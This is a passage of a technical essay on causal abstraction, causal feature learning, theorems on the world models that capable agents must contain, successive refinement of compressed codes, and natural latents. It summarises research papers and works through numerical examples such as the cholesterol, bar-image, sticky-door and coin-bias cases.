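| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Share of people | Risk of heart disease |
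|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 48% | 40% |
| High | Low | Medium | 12% | 10% |
| Low | High | Medium | 32% | 80% |
| High | High | High | 8% | 30% |

Someone who observes only total cholesterol finds a 61% risk among people with a medium level. But a drug that brings people to a medium level leaves them with a risk of 10% or 80%, depending on which component it raises. Spirtes and Scheines call such an intervention ambiguous. A randomised trial would give the correct risk for the drug it tested, but it wouldn't show that another drug could produce the same level and have the opposite effect.

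In a second version of the example, the risk of heart disease is 10% when total cholesterol is low, 30% when it is medium and 80% when it is high, regardless of which component is raised. Setting the total to medium now has a single effect on heart disease risk. But HDL also causes another disease, with a probability of 20% when HDL is low and 90% when it is high. The intervention's effect on that disease is still ambiguous, because it depends on whether HDL is the component raised.

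A coarse variable can be acted on as a cause of an outcome only if the states it merges all have the same effect on that outcome. Xia and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, call this the abstract invariance condition. Their formal version requires the same effect in every individual case, not just on average. A variable that merges two drugs would fail it if each drug cures half of all patients, but a different half. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) notes that not every application needs the full condition, and suggests grouping states into finer classes when the condition fails.

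### Two routes to the same answer

Causal abstraction extends this condition from single variables to whole models. *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018) defines it for a detailed model, a coarse model and a map from the states of one to the states of the other. There are two ways to get a coarse answer about an intervention:

1. Intervene in the detailed model, work out the result, and then coarse-grain it.
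2. Coarse-grain the intervention first, and work out its result in the coarse model.

The coarse model is an abstraction of the detailed one if both routes give the same answer for every allowed intervention under all background conditions. In the second cholesterol example, both routes give a 30% risk of heart disease for "high HDL, low LDL". In the first example, the detailed model gives a 10% risk for one way of reaching a medium level and 80% for the other, but a coarse model can give only one risk for that level.

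The word "allowed" matters. If someone raises only LDL, total cholesterol becomes medium or high depending on the person's HDL, so this intervention has no coarse counterpart and the definition leaves it out. Some coarse interventions may make no sense either. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, ask what it would mean to change a gas's temperature while holding its pressure and volume constant. A model that has to cover fewer interventions passes the test more easily, so anyone who calls a coarse variable a cause should say which interventions they have in mind. (The same definition applies to neural networks, where *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) tests it by swapping internal values between inputs.)

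### When the two routes nearly agree

Beckers and colleagues argue that scientific models are usually only approximate abstractions. They measure the error of an abstraction as the largest distance between the detailed model's result and the abstract model's result, over all allowed interventions and background conditions.

Suppose a coarse model of the house predicts that the kitchen warms by half the sum of the two radiators' outputs, and this prediction is off by half the difference between them. If people may only use the thermostat, and it keeps the outputs within 0.2 of each other, the prediction is never off by more than 0.1 degrees. If they may also set each radiator separately, the error can be as large as half the largest difference they can create.

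The worst case can be too strict a standard. People who set a room to 70°F don't consider superheating one corner and freezing the rest, and a heater with a fan makes an even temperature likely. Beckers and colleagues therefore also define a version that averages over the likely ways of carrying out an intervention. Other distances are possible, such as the Jensen-Shannon distance, which *Jointly Learning Consistent Causal Abstractions Over Multiple Interventional Distributions* (2023) uses to compare the two probability distributions.

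Xia and Bareinboim instead build the averaging into the coarse model. In their example, two insurance companies offer two cheap plans and an expensive one. Insurers approve 90% of claims under the first cheap plan and 10% under the second. A data scientist merges both into "cheap", so "give this customer a cheap plan" is ambiguous. Xia and Bareinboim interpret it as a draw from the company's usual mix of cheap plans. The first company's mix is 80% good plans, so the chance of approval is

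0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%.

It is 26% for the second company, whose mix is the reverse. A coarse model built this way provably agrees with the detailed one on every coarse question, including questions about what would have happened otherwise, provided that all coarse interventions are interpreted this way.

In the detailed model, the company affects approval only through the plan. The repair adds a direct effect of the company on approval to the coarse model, because knowing the company helps to determine what "cheap" means. An investigator who found this direct effect in a predictor's compressed model could mistake it for a mechanism in the world. The 74% figure also holds only while the first company keeps its usual mix of plans. If a regulator made it offer only the worse cheap plan, approval would fall to 10%.

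### Predictive classes and causal classes

So far we have assumed that we know the effects of the detailed interventions. In *Visual Causal Feature Learning*, Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2014) ask how far prediction can substitute for this knowledge. Two images belong to the same predictive class if *seeing* either one gives the same forecast of some behaviour, and to the same causal class if *showing* either one, without changing anything else, makes the behaviour equally likely.

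In their main example, a hidden coin decides whether an image contains a vertical bar and also affects the behaviour directly. A second coin decides whether the image contains a horizontal bar and affects the behaviour only through the image. Suppose the behaviour has a probability of 10%, plus 60 percentage points if the first coin lands heads and 20 points if the image has a horizontal bar.

| Image | Forecast on seeing it | Probability when someone shows it |
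|---|---|---|
| No bars | 10% | 40% |
| Horizontal bar | 30% | 60% |
| Vertical bar | 70% | 40% |
| Both bars | 90% | 60% |

Choosing an image by hand doesn't affect the first coin, so the last column averages over heads and tails. Each of the two causal classes merges two of the four predictive classes.

The Causal Coarsening Theorem shows that for almost all probability distributions, as in this example, each causal class consists of one or more whole predictive classes. An experimenter can therefore sort the images by forecast, test one image from each class, and merge the classes that have the same effect. Here that takes four tests, however many images there are.

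An exception requires two images with the same forecast but different effects, which is possible only if the hidden common cause exactly offsets the difference in effects. Suppose the first coin and the horizontal bar each add 30 points. Seeing either bar alone then gives a forecast of 40%, but showing the horizontal bar gives 55% and showing the vertical bar gives 25%. If either contribution were 31 points instead, the forecasts would differ and the theorem would hold again. Chalupka and colleagues show that exceptions require the probabilities to satisfy an exact equation, which holds for only a vanishing share of distributions.

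The 2014 paper states the theorem for distributions that share a given set of predictive classes. This condition is too strong, because requiring two images to have the same forecast can force the coincidence the theorem is meant to rule out. *Causal Feature Learning in the Social Sciences* (2025) gives a version that instead fixes the causal classes and the pattern of confounding, and extends it to continuous variables by dividing them into bins.

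A result that holds for almost all distributions may still fail for many of those found in practice. Kinney and Watson (2020), in *Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents*, point out that such results matter only if one accepts mathematical volume as a guide to which distributions are likely. Control systems, for example, produce exact cancellations by design. If a thermostat holds a room at 20 degrees whatever the weather, the heating level doesn't help predict the room's temperature, even though setting the heating by hand would change the temperature.

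The theorem also covers only causes among the observed variables. All positions of a barometer's needle are in one causal class with respect to a storm, because none of them affects the storm. The air pressure that moves the needle isn't one of the variables being classified.

### What a compressed predictor merges

A lossless predictor of the behaviour distinguishes all four predictive classes. Four experiments are then enough to identify which of its distinctions is the causal variable, the horizontal bar.

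Suppose the predictor can have only two internal states. The four kinds of image are equally common, and knowing which kind is present gives 0.325 bits of information about the behaviour. Recording only the vertical bar keeps 0.278 bits, or 86%, which is more than any other way of sorting the images into two groups keeps. Recording only the horizontal bar keeps 0.029 bits. The best two-state predictor therefore drops the horizontal bar, which is the only feature of the image that affects the behaviour.

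Each of the predictor's states also merges images from both causal classes. Choosing an image that puts the predictor in its vertical-bar state leads to the behaviour 40% or 60% of the time, depending on whether the image also has a horizontal bar. Experiments can reveal this ambiguity but can't recover the missing distinction from the predictor's state. A similar loss can happen before learning starts if the instruments merge states with different effects. *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt, 2015) leaves open what its method does in that case.

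Chalupka and colleagues also prove that the causal classes are the coarsest description that keeps all the information about effects. A predictor can merge these classes further and still have an unambiguous cause only if it also merges some of the effects. In a simulation of 100 neurons, a horizontal bar triggers a pulse of activity with probability 80%, and a vertical bar triggers a rhythm with the same probability. "Horizontal bar present" is a well-defined cause of the pulse, whatever else the image contains. "Vertical bar present" is not a well-defined cause of the pulse, because the probability of a pulse is then 0 or 80%, depending on whether there is also a horizontal bar. According to Chalupka and colleagues, almost no systems allow coarser causes of this kind, and finding some is a strong sign of separate physical mechanisms.

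### Causes that differ only slightly

Requiring exactly equal effects can also prevent useful merging. In an example from Kinney and Watson, 2.6% of people who smoke Marlboro die before age 50, compared with 2.4% of those who smoke other brands and 0.1% of non-smokers. The rule keeps the brands separate because of the 0.2-point difference between them. Chalupka and colleagues' method also groups effects, and here it merges dying before 50 with dying after 90, because the two are equally likely within each group of smokers and among non-smokers.

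Kinney and Watson propose grouping outcomes and actions by what is at stake for the person deciding. They merge outcomes that are worth the same and divide actions into those with the highest expected utility and all others. In their example, not smoking has a utility of 1,947, smoking Marlboro 1,772 and smoking other brands 1,729, so the two kinds of smoking go in the same group.

Sorting options into two classes, the best one and all the others, is enough for a single choice from a fixed list. But the second class would group an option that is almost the best with one that is disastrous, so if the best option became unavailable, the agent would not know which of the others to choose. A limited predictor that compressed its options this way would have to learn again whenever the list changed.

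### The causal information bottleneck

Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen (2024), in *The Causal Information Bottleneck and Optimal Causal Variable Abstractions*, offer a more gradual trade-off. The ordinary information bottleneck rewards a compressed version Z of X for what it reveals about Y. Theirs rewards Z for how much control over Y it gives someone who sets it. They minimise

I(X;Z) − β × I_c(Y | do(Z)),

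where the last term, the causal information gain, is

I_c(Y | do(Z)) = H(Y) − average of H(Y | do(Z = z)).

This is the drop in uncertainty about Y that comes from setting Z. It can be negative, because an intervention can leave Y less certain than before.

Setting Z is ambiguous if Z merges values of X that have different effects, so Simoes and colleagues need a convention too. They average the effects of the merged values, treating all values of X as equally likely to be chosen. This rule gives a cheap plan from either insurance company a 50% chance of approval, whereas Xia and Bareinboim's rule gives 74% for one company and 26% for the other. Both results are correct, but for different ways of handing out plans.

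In the example with the bars, the two bottlenecks prefer opposite codes:

| Code | Rate (bits) | Information from seeing it (bits) | Information from setting it (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical bar | 1 | 0.278 | 0 |
| Horizontal bar | 1 | 0.029 | 0.029 |

Simoes and colleagues tested their method on three small simulated systems and reported how often it found the correct code when the objective rewarded control but not compression.

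- In the first, Y depends on whether X is odd or even, and nothing confounds the two. The method found the correct code in every run, and the ordinary bottleneck found it as well.
- In the second, two binary inputs affect Y only through their sum, while a third variable affects both Y and the first input. The method recovered the sum in 98% of runs. The ordinary bottleneck, also limited to three values, merged (0,0) with (0,1), which have different effects, and separated (0,1) from (1,0), which have the same one.
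- In the third, four mutations occur in two strains of mice that differ in body mass. Two of the mutations strengthen each other's effect on body mass, a third weakens their joint effect, and the fourth does nothing. The method found the correct code in 95% of runs. The ordinary bottleneck missed the third mutation's protective role, and its code depended partly on the useless fourth one, which is correlated with the strain.

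These success rates are little evidence of how well the method works when bits are limited, because those runs gave compression no weight and used the correct number of code values. Simoes and colleagues prove that, with these settings, the best code is exactly the set of causal classes that Chalupka and colleagues defined. They had no known answer to compare with for intermediate trade-offs, so they checked only that control didn't fall when they gave it more weight. They couldn't adapt the Blahut-Arimoto steps to the new objective, so they used gradient descent with several starts and added random jumps for the two harder systems, but the search can still get stuck in a local optimum.

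The method works with discrete variables and must know the effect of every detailed intervention, or be able to calculate it. In the experiments, Simoes and colleagues calculated the effects from observations by assuming that all the confounding runs through a variable W that they could observe:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(w) × P(y | x, w), summed over w.

This is the backdoor adjustment. It compares cases with the same w and then weights the results by how common each w is. It requires the variables W to block every non-causal connection between X and Y, which the data alone can't establish.

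Every value of X must also occur with every value of W. In the second experiment, according to the paper's printed equations, the inputs (0,1) never occur when the confounder is active, so observation alone can't reveal their effect in that case. The bars have the same problem. Even someone who could see the first coin would never find a vertical bar on a day when it landed tails, and would have to show one then to find out what happens.

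## What must a capable agent's model get right?

The two-state predictor could ignore the horizontal bar because it only had to forecast the behaviour, not cause it. An agent that had to choose the image would do worse if it ignored the bar. Several theorems generalise this point by showing what information an agent's behaviour must contain if the agent performs well across a range of tasks.

### From good regulators to robust agents

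The oldest of these results is the good regulator theorem. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, concluded that any regulator that is "maximally both successful and simple" must match the structure of the system it regulates. The proof supports a weaker claim than the title. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, point out that it covers only regulators that aren't unnecessarily complex. The "model" can also contain no information about the system's state, because a regulator that takes the same action in every state still counts as a model.

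Virgo and colleagues prove a repaired version. If a regulator can keep things within acceptable limits indefinitely, an observer can always interpret the regulator's internal states as beliefs about its environment that are updated consistently by its inputs. But the observer chooses what counts as acceptable, and the beliefs may be trivial, so success at a single task guarantees very little about a model.

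Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, require much more of the agent, which must keep its regret low under interventions on its environment and under random mixtures of them. They assume that the agent knows which intervention has taken place and that its decision doesn't affect the environment, just as a diagnosis doesn't change the disease. For almost all such tasks, the choices of a perfectly adaptable agent determine the complete causal model of the variables that affect its reward, including variables the agent doesn't observe.

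The proof looks for the point at which the agent changes its mind. Say a fishing crew gains 1 by sailing on a calm day, loses 1 by sailing in a storm and gets 0 by staying in port. Let x be the chance of a storm when someone sets the air pressure to low. The crew learns that this will happen with probability q, and that otherwise someone will prevent storms altogether. The chance of a storm is then qx, so a perfect crew stops sailing when qx exceeds ½. If it stops at q = 0.625, then

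x = 0.5/0.625 = 80%.

A crew that may lose up to 0.1 on average could switch anywhere between q = 0.56 and q = 0.69, so the estimate of x could range from 73% to 89%. If high pressure led to storms 78% of the time, the crew's choices might not reveal that pressure makes any difference. Richens and Everitt prove that the recovered model can omit weak causal links, and that its error grows in proportion to regret when regret is small.

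"Almost all" excludes finely tuned cases, such as a cause that changes how much an outcome varies but not its average, and so never changes the best decision. The requirement that the agent cope with interventions on every relevant variable is the more serious restriction. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had a new treatment. To keep making good decisions without retraining, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects the patients' diseases and symptoms.

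### Many goals in one environment

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) keeps the environment fixed and varies the goals. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always sees the current one. When the agent takes action a in state s, the next state is s′ with probability P(s′|s,a). These transition probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other. A world model here is a set of estimates of these probabilities.

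The simplest goals are to reach a certain state or take a certain action, now, at the next step or eventually. An investigator can chain such goals in a fixed order and join chains with "or". For example, a maintenance robot might have to either carry out a sequence of repairs or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth n of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest chain.

An agent has a failure rate of at most δ at depth n if, for every goal up to that depth, it succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible policy. If the best policy achieves a goal 60% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 must achieve it at least 54% of the time.

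### Reading a probability from a choice

Imagine that an investigator wants to know the probability P that pushing a sticky door opens it, and can observe only the agent's first move. The investigator gives the agent an either-or goal:

- make move a first, and then have the door open on at most k of 25 pushes, or
- make move b first, and then have it open on more than k of 25 pushes.

The agent can't influence how often the door opens, so its first move is a bet. The investigator repeats the question for k = 0, 1, 2 and so on. A good agent bets on "more than k" while k is small and on "at most k" once k is large. If P is 0.3, the switch comes here:

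| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k | Bet of an agent with δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 34% | 66% | More than 6 |
| 7 | 51% | 49% | Either |
| 8 | 68% | 32% | At most 8 |

The agent can therefore switch at 7 or at 8. Dividing by 25 gives an estimate of 0.28 or 0.32.

Each push adds two sub-goals, one for reaching the door and pushing it and one for what happens next. The first move adds one more, so 25 pushes make a goal of depth 51. Richens and colleagues prove that, for any depth n above 1, the error in the estimate is at most

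√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

With n = 51 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.105 for P = 0.5 and about 0.021 for P = 0.01. For P = 0.3 the limit is 0.097, nearly five times the actual error in the example, because the formula has to hold for every combination of P, n and δ. When δ is small and the goals are long, the error shrinks faster than the limit does.

Longer goals can also make up for unreliability. With δ = 0.9, the limit for P = 0.5 rises to 0.316, but increasing the number of pushes from 25 to 225 brings it back down to 0.105. So an agent that fails often can still contain an accurate model, provided it fails no more often on very long goals.

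### Rare transitions

For P = 0.01, an error of 0.021 is about twice the probability. The door stays shut through all 25 pushes 78% of the time, so the best bet is always "at most k", even for k = 0, and the investigator estimates P as zero. An agent that treated the door as permanently jammed would place the same bets. With a perfect agent, the investigator would estimate zero for any P below about 2.7%. A 1% event is more likely than not to happen at least once only after 69 pushes, which require a depth of 139. The formula guarantees an error of at most half the probability only with 440 or more pushes.

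These numbers depend on how rare a transition is, not on how much harm it does. A 1% chance that a bridge collapses could be missing from the recovered model just as easily as a 1% chance that a door opens.

Richens and colleagues conclude that agents with imperfect success or limited depth need not learn some rare transitions. That follows for the either-or goals in their proof, but other goals of the same depth can require more knowledge. If the agent can also toss a fair coin, the investigator could make it commit either to opening the door with one push, which has a 1% chance, or to getting seven heads in a row, which has a 0.8% chance. An agent with a failure rate of 0.1 has to choose the door, and it would have no reason to do so if it treated the door as jammed. How much an agent must know about rare events therefore depends on which alternatives it has to compare them with to meet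 its goals.

### Agents that care only about the next step

By contrast, an agent whose goals all concern the next state only has to know which action is most likely to succeed. Given two actions, it would choose the first whether their chances of success were 90% and 20% or 2% and 1%. Richens and colleagues prove that even when such an agent is optimal, its choices rank the actions but leave any single transition probability anywhere between 0 and 1.

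### Testing the method

Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of their method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. They trained ten agents at each training length, from 500 to 10,000 random steps, and then estimated the environment's transition probabilities from the agents' choices alone.

| Goal depth | Average error after 500 training steps | Average error after 10,000 steps |
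|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.034 |
| 100 | 0.156 | 0.032 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.031 |

Every agent violated the theorem's assumption by failing completely on some goals, but the average error still fell as the agents became able to handle deeper goals. Beyond a depth of about 100, using deeper goals hardly reduced the error, probably because the remaining error was in the agents' own knowledge.

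These agents planned with an explicit model of the environment. The experiment therefore shows that the method can recover a model from behaviour, but it isn't evidence that agents built without an explicit model acquire one.

### Random choices and hidden states

The original proof assumes that the agent never acts at random and always sees the true state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions. For agents that act at random, the failure rate has to be below ½. An agent that tossed a coin for every either-or goal would win half its bets, and so at least half as many as the best policy, but its choices would contain no information about the door. The paper also shows that simpler goals are enough, such as a choice between "the door opens on every one of r pushes" and "it stays shut on every one of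 s pushes".

The theorem holds even for an agent that can't observe anything about its environment. The goals have no deadline, so an agent that wanders at random will eventually make all 25 pushes, and only its first bet takes any knowledge. The goals also refer to true states, so the agent can achieve one without being able to tell that it has. To win these bets reliably, the agent would have to contain the right probabilities, but the theorem doesn't explain how it could have learned them.

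Cifuentes notes that even an optimal agent need not know the underlying world if its goals refer only to what it observes. In the source with two hidden states, for example, swapping the two probabilities doesn't change the statistics of the output.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) takes this second route and uses bets about future observations. A capable agent must then get its forecasts right, which make up the predictive state, but it need not get the hidden state right. Simple bets don't require precise forecasts, because an agent that bets on the more likely outcome acts the same way whether the chance of a storm is 60% or 90%. To recover the agent's forecast, the investigator can let it choose between winning if there is a storm and winning a lottery with known odds. With ten evenly spaced lotteries, perfect choices determine the chance of a storm to within 5 percentage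 points.

Nayebi also replaces the worst-case failure rate with average regret, which is easier to measure and allows the agent to do badly on some goals. However, this gives a weaker guarantee when the agent sees the true state. Longer goals bring the error bound as close to zero as one likes under the worst-case condition, but with an average the bound never falls below roughly the average regret, because the agent could have learned nothing about a few transitions and still do well on the rest.

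### Effects without counterfactuals

If choosing an action counts as an intervention, the transition probabilities describe its effects. Nayebi proves that these probabilities don't generally determine what would have happened if the agent had acted differently.

Suppose two machines each have two levers, and each lever opens a gate half the time. In the first machine, a hidden coin toss before each pull decides whether both levers will work or neither will. In the second, the toss decides which lever will work. If an agent pulls the left lever and the gate stays shut, the right lever would also have failed in the first machine but would have worked in the second. Because the agent can pull only one lever per toss, every goal has the same chance of success with either machine. The agent could therefore achieve all its goals as often as possible without containing any information about which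 machine it is using.

### What memory has to keep apart

An agent with hidden variables in its environment must use its memory to tell situations apart. If its memory merges a history followed by a storm 90% of the time with one followed by a storm 10% of the time, it has to bet the same way after both. It then wins half its bets on average instead of 90%, a relative regret of 44%. Nayebi generalizes this into a limit on how often a low-regret agent can merge histories that call for opposite, confident bets. Merging histories with storm chances of 90% and 60% would cause no regret in simple bets, because a storm is the better bet after both.

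*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) defines which worlds an agent can safely confuse. Two worlds are control-equivalent, for a given set of goals, if the same actions are near-optimal in both for every goal and in every state. Suppose a bridge collapses once in 1,000 crossings in one world and once in 500 in another, and crossing it is the best choice in both. An agent doesn't need to know which of these worlds it is in. Value equivalence is a similar idea, but it compares values instead of actions. Two control-equivalent worlds can stop being equivalent when a goal is added, for example if the agent also has to predict how long the bridge will last.

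An agent doesn't always have to distinguish worlds that aren't control-equivalent, because they may still share some good actions. Yamin and colleagues prove that its memory must distinguish two worlds if every good policy is likely to reach a certain state where no action is good in both. Suppose a good policy always reaches this state, a wrong action there lowers the agent's result by 0.5, and the agent's average result is within 0.05 of the best possible in each world. If later rewards aren't discounted, the agent can choose wrongly there at most 0.05/0.5 = 10% of the time. Someone who could read its memory perfectly could then tell the two worlds apart at least 90% of the time.

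### A fork with hidden controls

Yamin and colleagues illustrated this with a small grid in which a corridor leads to a fork. The agent knows whether its goal is at the end of the upper or the lower arm. In half the episodes, the "up" and "down" controls are swapped, and the agent can discover this only by trying them at the fork. They trained each type of agent eight times. They tried to identify the world from the agent's internal state when it returned to the fork. They also trained a separate network to predict the agent's next position from that state and the agent's action.

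| Agent | Reached the goal | World identified on return to the fork | Errors in predicting the next position (without the internal state) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 19% | 50% | 28% (28%) |
| Sees the last three steps | 88% | 97% | 33% (47%) |
| Recurrent, sees positions | 75% | 97% | 17% (46%) |
| Recurrent, sees positions and actions | 78% | 100% | 28% (48%) |

An agent without memory could reach the goal half the time by always choosing the same control for each goal. The trained memoryless agents did worse because they often failed to commit to either arm. Memoryless agents that were told which world they were in reached the goal every time. Recurrent agents with the same information reached it only 78% of the time, so their failures probably came more from training than from what they remembered.

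The experiment doesn't strictly test the theorem, which compares the agent with the best policy for the world it is in. That policy turns the right way the first time. An agent without the label can't match it, because nothing in the corridor reveals which world it is in. On the first visit to the fork, the readout identified the world only 48% of the time. The theorem therefore doesn't cover agents that have to make a mistake to learn which world they are in. The experiment shows only that these agents remember what they learned.

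A second theorem by Yamin and colleagues shows that memory contains enough information to approximately reconstruct the transition probabilities if it is sufficient to estimate the value of every action for a set of extra goals about what happens at the next step. This assumption already includes most of the conclusion, because the values for these goals are themselves predictions of the next state.

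### Behaviour, features and the choice of states

These theorems all limit how much a capable agent can leave out, but most of them are about its behaviour. An environment with 20 states and five actions has 2,000 possible transitions, and asking about each with 25 values of k takes 50,000 questions. A lookup table could list the right first move for each question, along with directions for getting from any state to any other. An investigator could use this table to estimate every transition probability, although no single entry represents one.

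A neural network computes its choices from its internal activity, so the information must be somewhere in the network, but it needn't form a feature that anyone could read directly. Richens and colleagues say their theorem doesn't show that an agent uses the model to plan. An agent may also know more than the theorem implies, because it could have an accurate model and still choose badly through errors in planning. The results on memory constrain the agent's internals more directly. They show which situations its memory must distinguish, but not which features distinguish them.

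The investigator also has to choose a list of states before asking any questions. In the house with two radiators, asking about goals for the total heat would yield a model of the total. Asking about goals for each radiator would yield a model of both outputs if the agent were good at achieving those goals. The agent's answers wouldn't show whether it represents the total, the separate outputs or something else.

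Even perfect transition probabilities can leave causal questions open. If each state consists of two variables that change in the same step, the probabilities are almost always compatible with either one affecting the other. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent can achieve every goal in a fixed environment without knowing which variable affects the other. An agent that has to cope with interventions on either variable does need to know, so adapting to altered environments requires more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

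## When can one predictor's compressed variables be translated into another's?

An investigator who finds a feature in one predictor often wants to match it to a variable in another model, such as a meteorologist's or a second network's. Translating a variable means computing it from the other model's variables. In the simplest case, two predictors have the same data and task, but one has more bits.

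### The same task with more bits

Suppose two predictors track the same Gaussian latent with variance 16 under squared error. The smaller uses the best 1-bit code, which leaves an error of 4, and the larger uses the best 2-bit code, which leaves an error of 1. If the 2-bit code contains the 1-bit code, discarding the extra detail in the larger predictor's variable gives the smaller predictor's variable.

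Equitz and Cover (1991), in *Successive Refinement of Information*, call a source successively refinable if a code can reach the best rate for a coarse description and then, with an addendum, the best total rate for a finer one. They prove that this is possible exactly when the two optimal versions can form a chain,

source → fine version → coarse version,

in which the source gives no further information about the coarse version once the fine one is known. The codes that achieve this have a tree structure. The coarse description is the first part of the fine one, so it is a function of it.

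For the Gaussian latent, think of its value as the sum of three independent Gaussian pieces with variances 12, 3 and 1. The coarse version is the first piece, which leaves an error of 3 + 1 = 4. The fine version is the sum of the first two, which leaves an error of 1. The rates are

½ log₂(16/4) = 1 bit, then ½ log₂(4/1) = 1 bit more,

and the total equals the 2 bits that a direct description needs. With several independent latents, reverse water-filling never takes bits away from a latent as the budget grows, so a larger code can refine each latent separately.

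The theorem covers codes for long blocks of values. Equitz and Cover show that it fails when a predictor codes one Gaussian value at a time, because the best eight-level code doesn't subdivide the best four-level code. The four-level code has a boundary at 0.98 standard deviations, which falls inside an eight-level cell that runs from 0.50 to 1.05. Translating from eight levels to four would therefore give the wrong level about 3% of the time.

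The theorem also shows only that nested codes exist. Two predictors that learn separately may not end up with nested codes, just as two narrow networks trained on the same equally important features could keep different subsets of them.

### When more bits remove a distinction

For some sources, even the ideal codes don't nest. Equitz and Cover give a counterexample in which the source has three levels and the middle one is rare. If the pressure is low on 45% of days, medium on 10% and high on 45%, and the error is the number of levels by which the record is off, their equations give the following codes.

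| Budget (bits) | Entries that the best code uses |
|---|---|
| 0 | Medium |
| Up to 0.04 | Low, medium and high |
| 0.04 to 0.79 | Low and high |
| Above 0.79 | Low, medium and high |

At 0.017 bits, the entry "medium" raises the probability of medium pressure from 10% to 11%. At budgets between 0.04 and 0.79 bits, that probability is 10% after either entry. The larger code therefore contains no information about medium pressure, and the smaller code can't be computed from it. The missing information is tiny, but the predictor with more capacity lacks a distinction that the smaller one has.

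How often this happens depends on the source and the distortion. Equitz and Cover prove that refinement works for any source with finitely many values if all wrong values count equally. According to *Universality of Logarithmic Loss in Lossy Compression* (2017), it also works for all such sources when the code outputs probabilities and the distortion is the surprise at the true value. No, Ingber and Weissman (2015) note in *Strong Successive Refinability and Rate-Distortion-Complexity Tradeoff* that it fails for symmetric mixtures of Gaussians under squared error. Lastras and Berger (2001) show in *All sources are nearly successively refinable* that the loss under squared error is at most half a bit per value at each step, which matters much more for a predictor with one bit per value than for one with 20.

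The information bottleneck behaves similarly. *Exact and Soft Successive Refinement of the Information Bottleneck* (Charvin, Catenacci Volpi and Polani, 2023) proves that its codes nest when the signal and the target are jointly Gaussian, when both have two values, or when the signal determines the target. In other small examples, the coarse code contained some information that the fine one lacked, typically 1% to 10% of the total information processed. They compare this to teaching, where advanced students sometimes have to unlearn a simplification that was best for beginners.

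### Different tasks

Equitz and Cover assumed that both descriptions use the same distortion measure. Yang, Piantanida and Gündüz (2017), in *The Multi-layer Information Bottleneck Problem*, let the tasks differ and give a case where refinement fails completely, in which the signal has two independent parts and each task concerns one of them. For example, if wind and rain are independent, and one forecaster needs only the wind and another only the rain, an efficient code for the wind contains nothing about the rain, however many bits it uses. Changing how errors are weighted can have the same effect, since it can change which latent a 1-bit predictor keeps.

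The tasks can differ, though, as long as they reward the same distinctions. Yang and colleagues also prove that the codes nest when the targets are different noisy copies of the same binary signal, provided the rates decrease from one stage to the next.

### Two conditions for a natural latent

So far we have known how both predictors encode the source. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask what one agent can guarantee about another whose internal model it has never seen. Call the agents Alice and Bob. They give the same probabilities to two observables, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latents. Alice wants to be sure that Bob's latent determines hers. Wentworth and Lorell use two conditions:

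- **Mediation.** X₁ and X₂ are independent once the latent is known. The error is the information they still share, I(X₁;X₂|latent).
- **Redundancy.** X₁ alone determines the latent, and so does X₂ alone. The error is the larger of H(latent|X₁) and H(latent|X₂).

A latent that satisfies both conditions is a natural latent. Their standard example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. Any sizeable part of the gas reveals the temperature, and the detailed states of two distant parts are roughly independent given the temperature.

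The main theorem is that any latent that mediates determines every latent that is redundant. Suppose Bob's latent mediates and Alice's is redundant. Once the value of Bob's latent is fixed, X₁ and X₂ are independent. Alice's latent is a function of X₁ and also a function of X₂, and the two functions always agree. Two independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies, so Alice's latent has a single value for each value of Bob's. If both agents have natural latents, each latent determines the other.

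The converse explains why Alice needs redundancy. Bob could use X₁ itself as the latent, because X₁ trivially explains everything it shares with X₂. He could equally use X₂. A latent that every possible Bob can translate must therefore be a function of each observable alone. (Wentworth and Lorell also require Alice's latent to mediate. Otherwise she could choose a constant, which everyone can translate and which explains nothing.)

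With small errors the proof still works, and the uncertainty adds up:

H(Alice's latent | Bob's latent) ≤ Bob's mediation error + 2 × Alice's redundancy error.

The redundancy error counts twice because the proof reads Alice's latent once from each observable.

### The bias of a coin

Wentworth and Lorell consider a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Someone flips it 1,000 times and notes the median result, which is the side that came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips.

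The coin's bias mediates perfectly because the flips are independent given the bias. The first batch's majority is almost redundant, since seeing only the second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about it. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from coins whose bias is within about 0.03 of fair, which make up 6% of the possibilities and leave up to 1 bit of uncertainty each. The theorem guarantees that the bias determines the majority to within 2 × 0.058 ≈ 0.12 bits. Because the first batch determines its own majority exactly, one of the two errors is zero, and the bound tightens to 0.058 bits.

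This example illustrates the theorem with two different latents, neither of which is a natural latent by itself. The two batches share about 3.9 bits of information, and the majority accounts for only 0.94 of them, so it mediates badly. The exact bias mediates perfectly, but no finite number of flips reveals it exactly. A compromise is to record which of ten equal intervals contains the bias. I estimate from the same model that this gives a redundancy error of roughly 0.3 bits and a mediation error of roughly 1 bit. Finer intervals reduce the mediation error but increase the redundancy error.

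### When there is nothing natural to find

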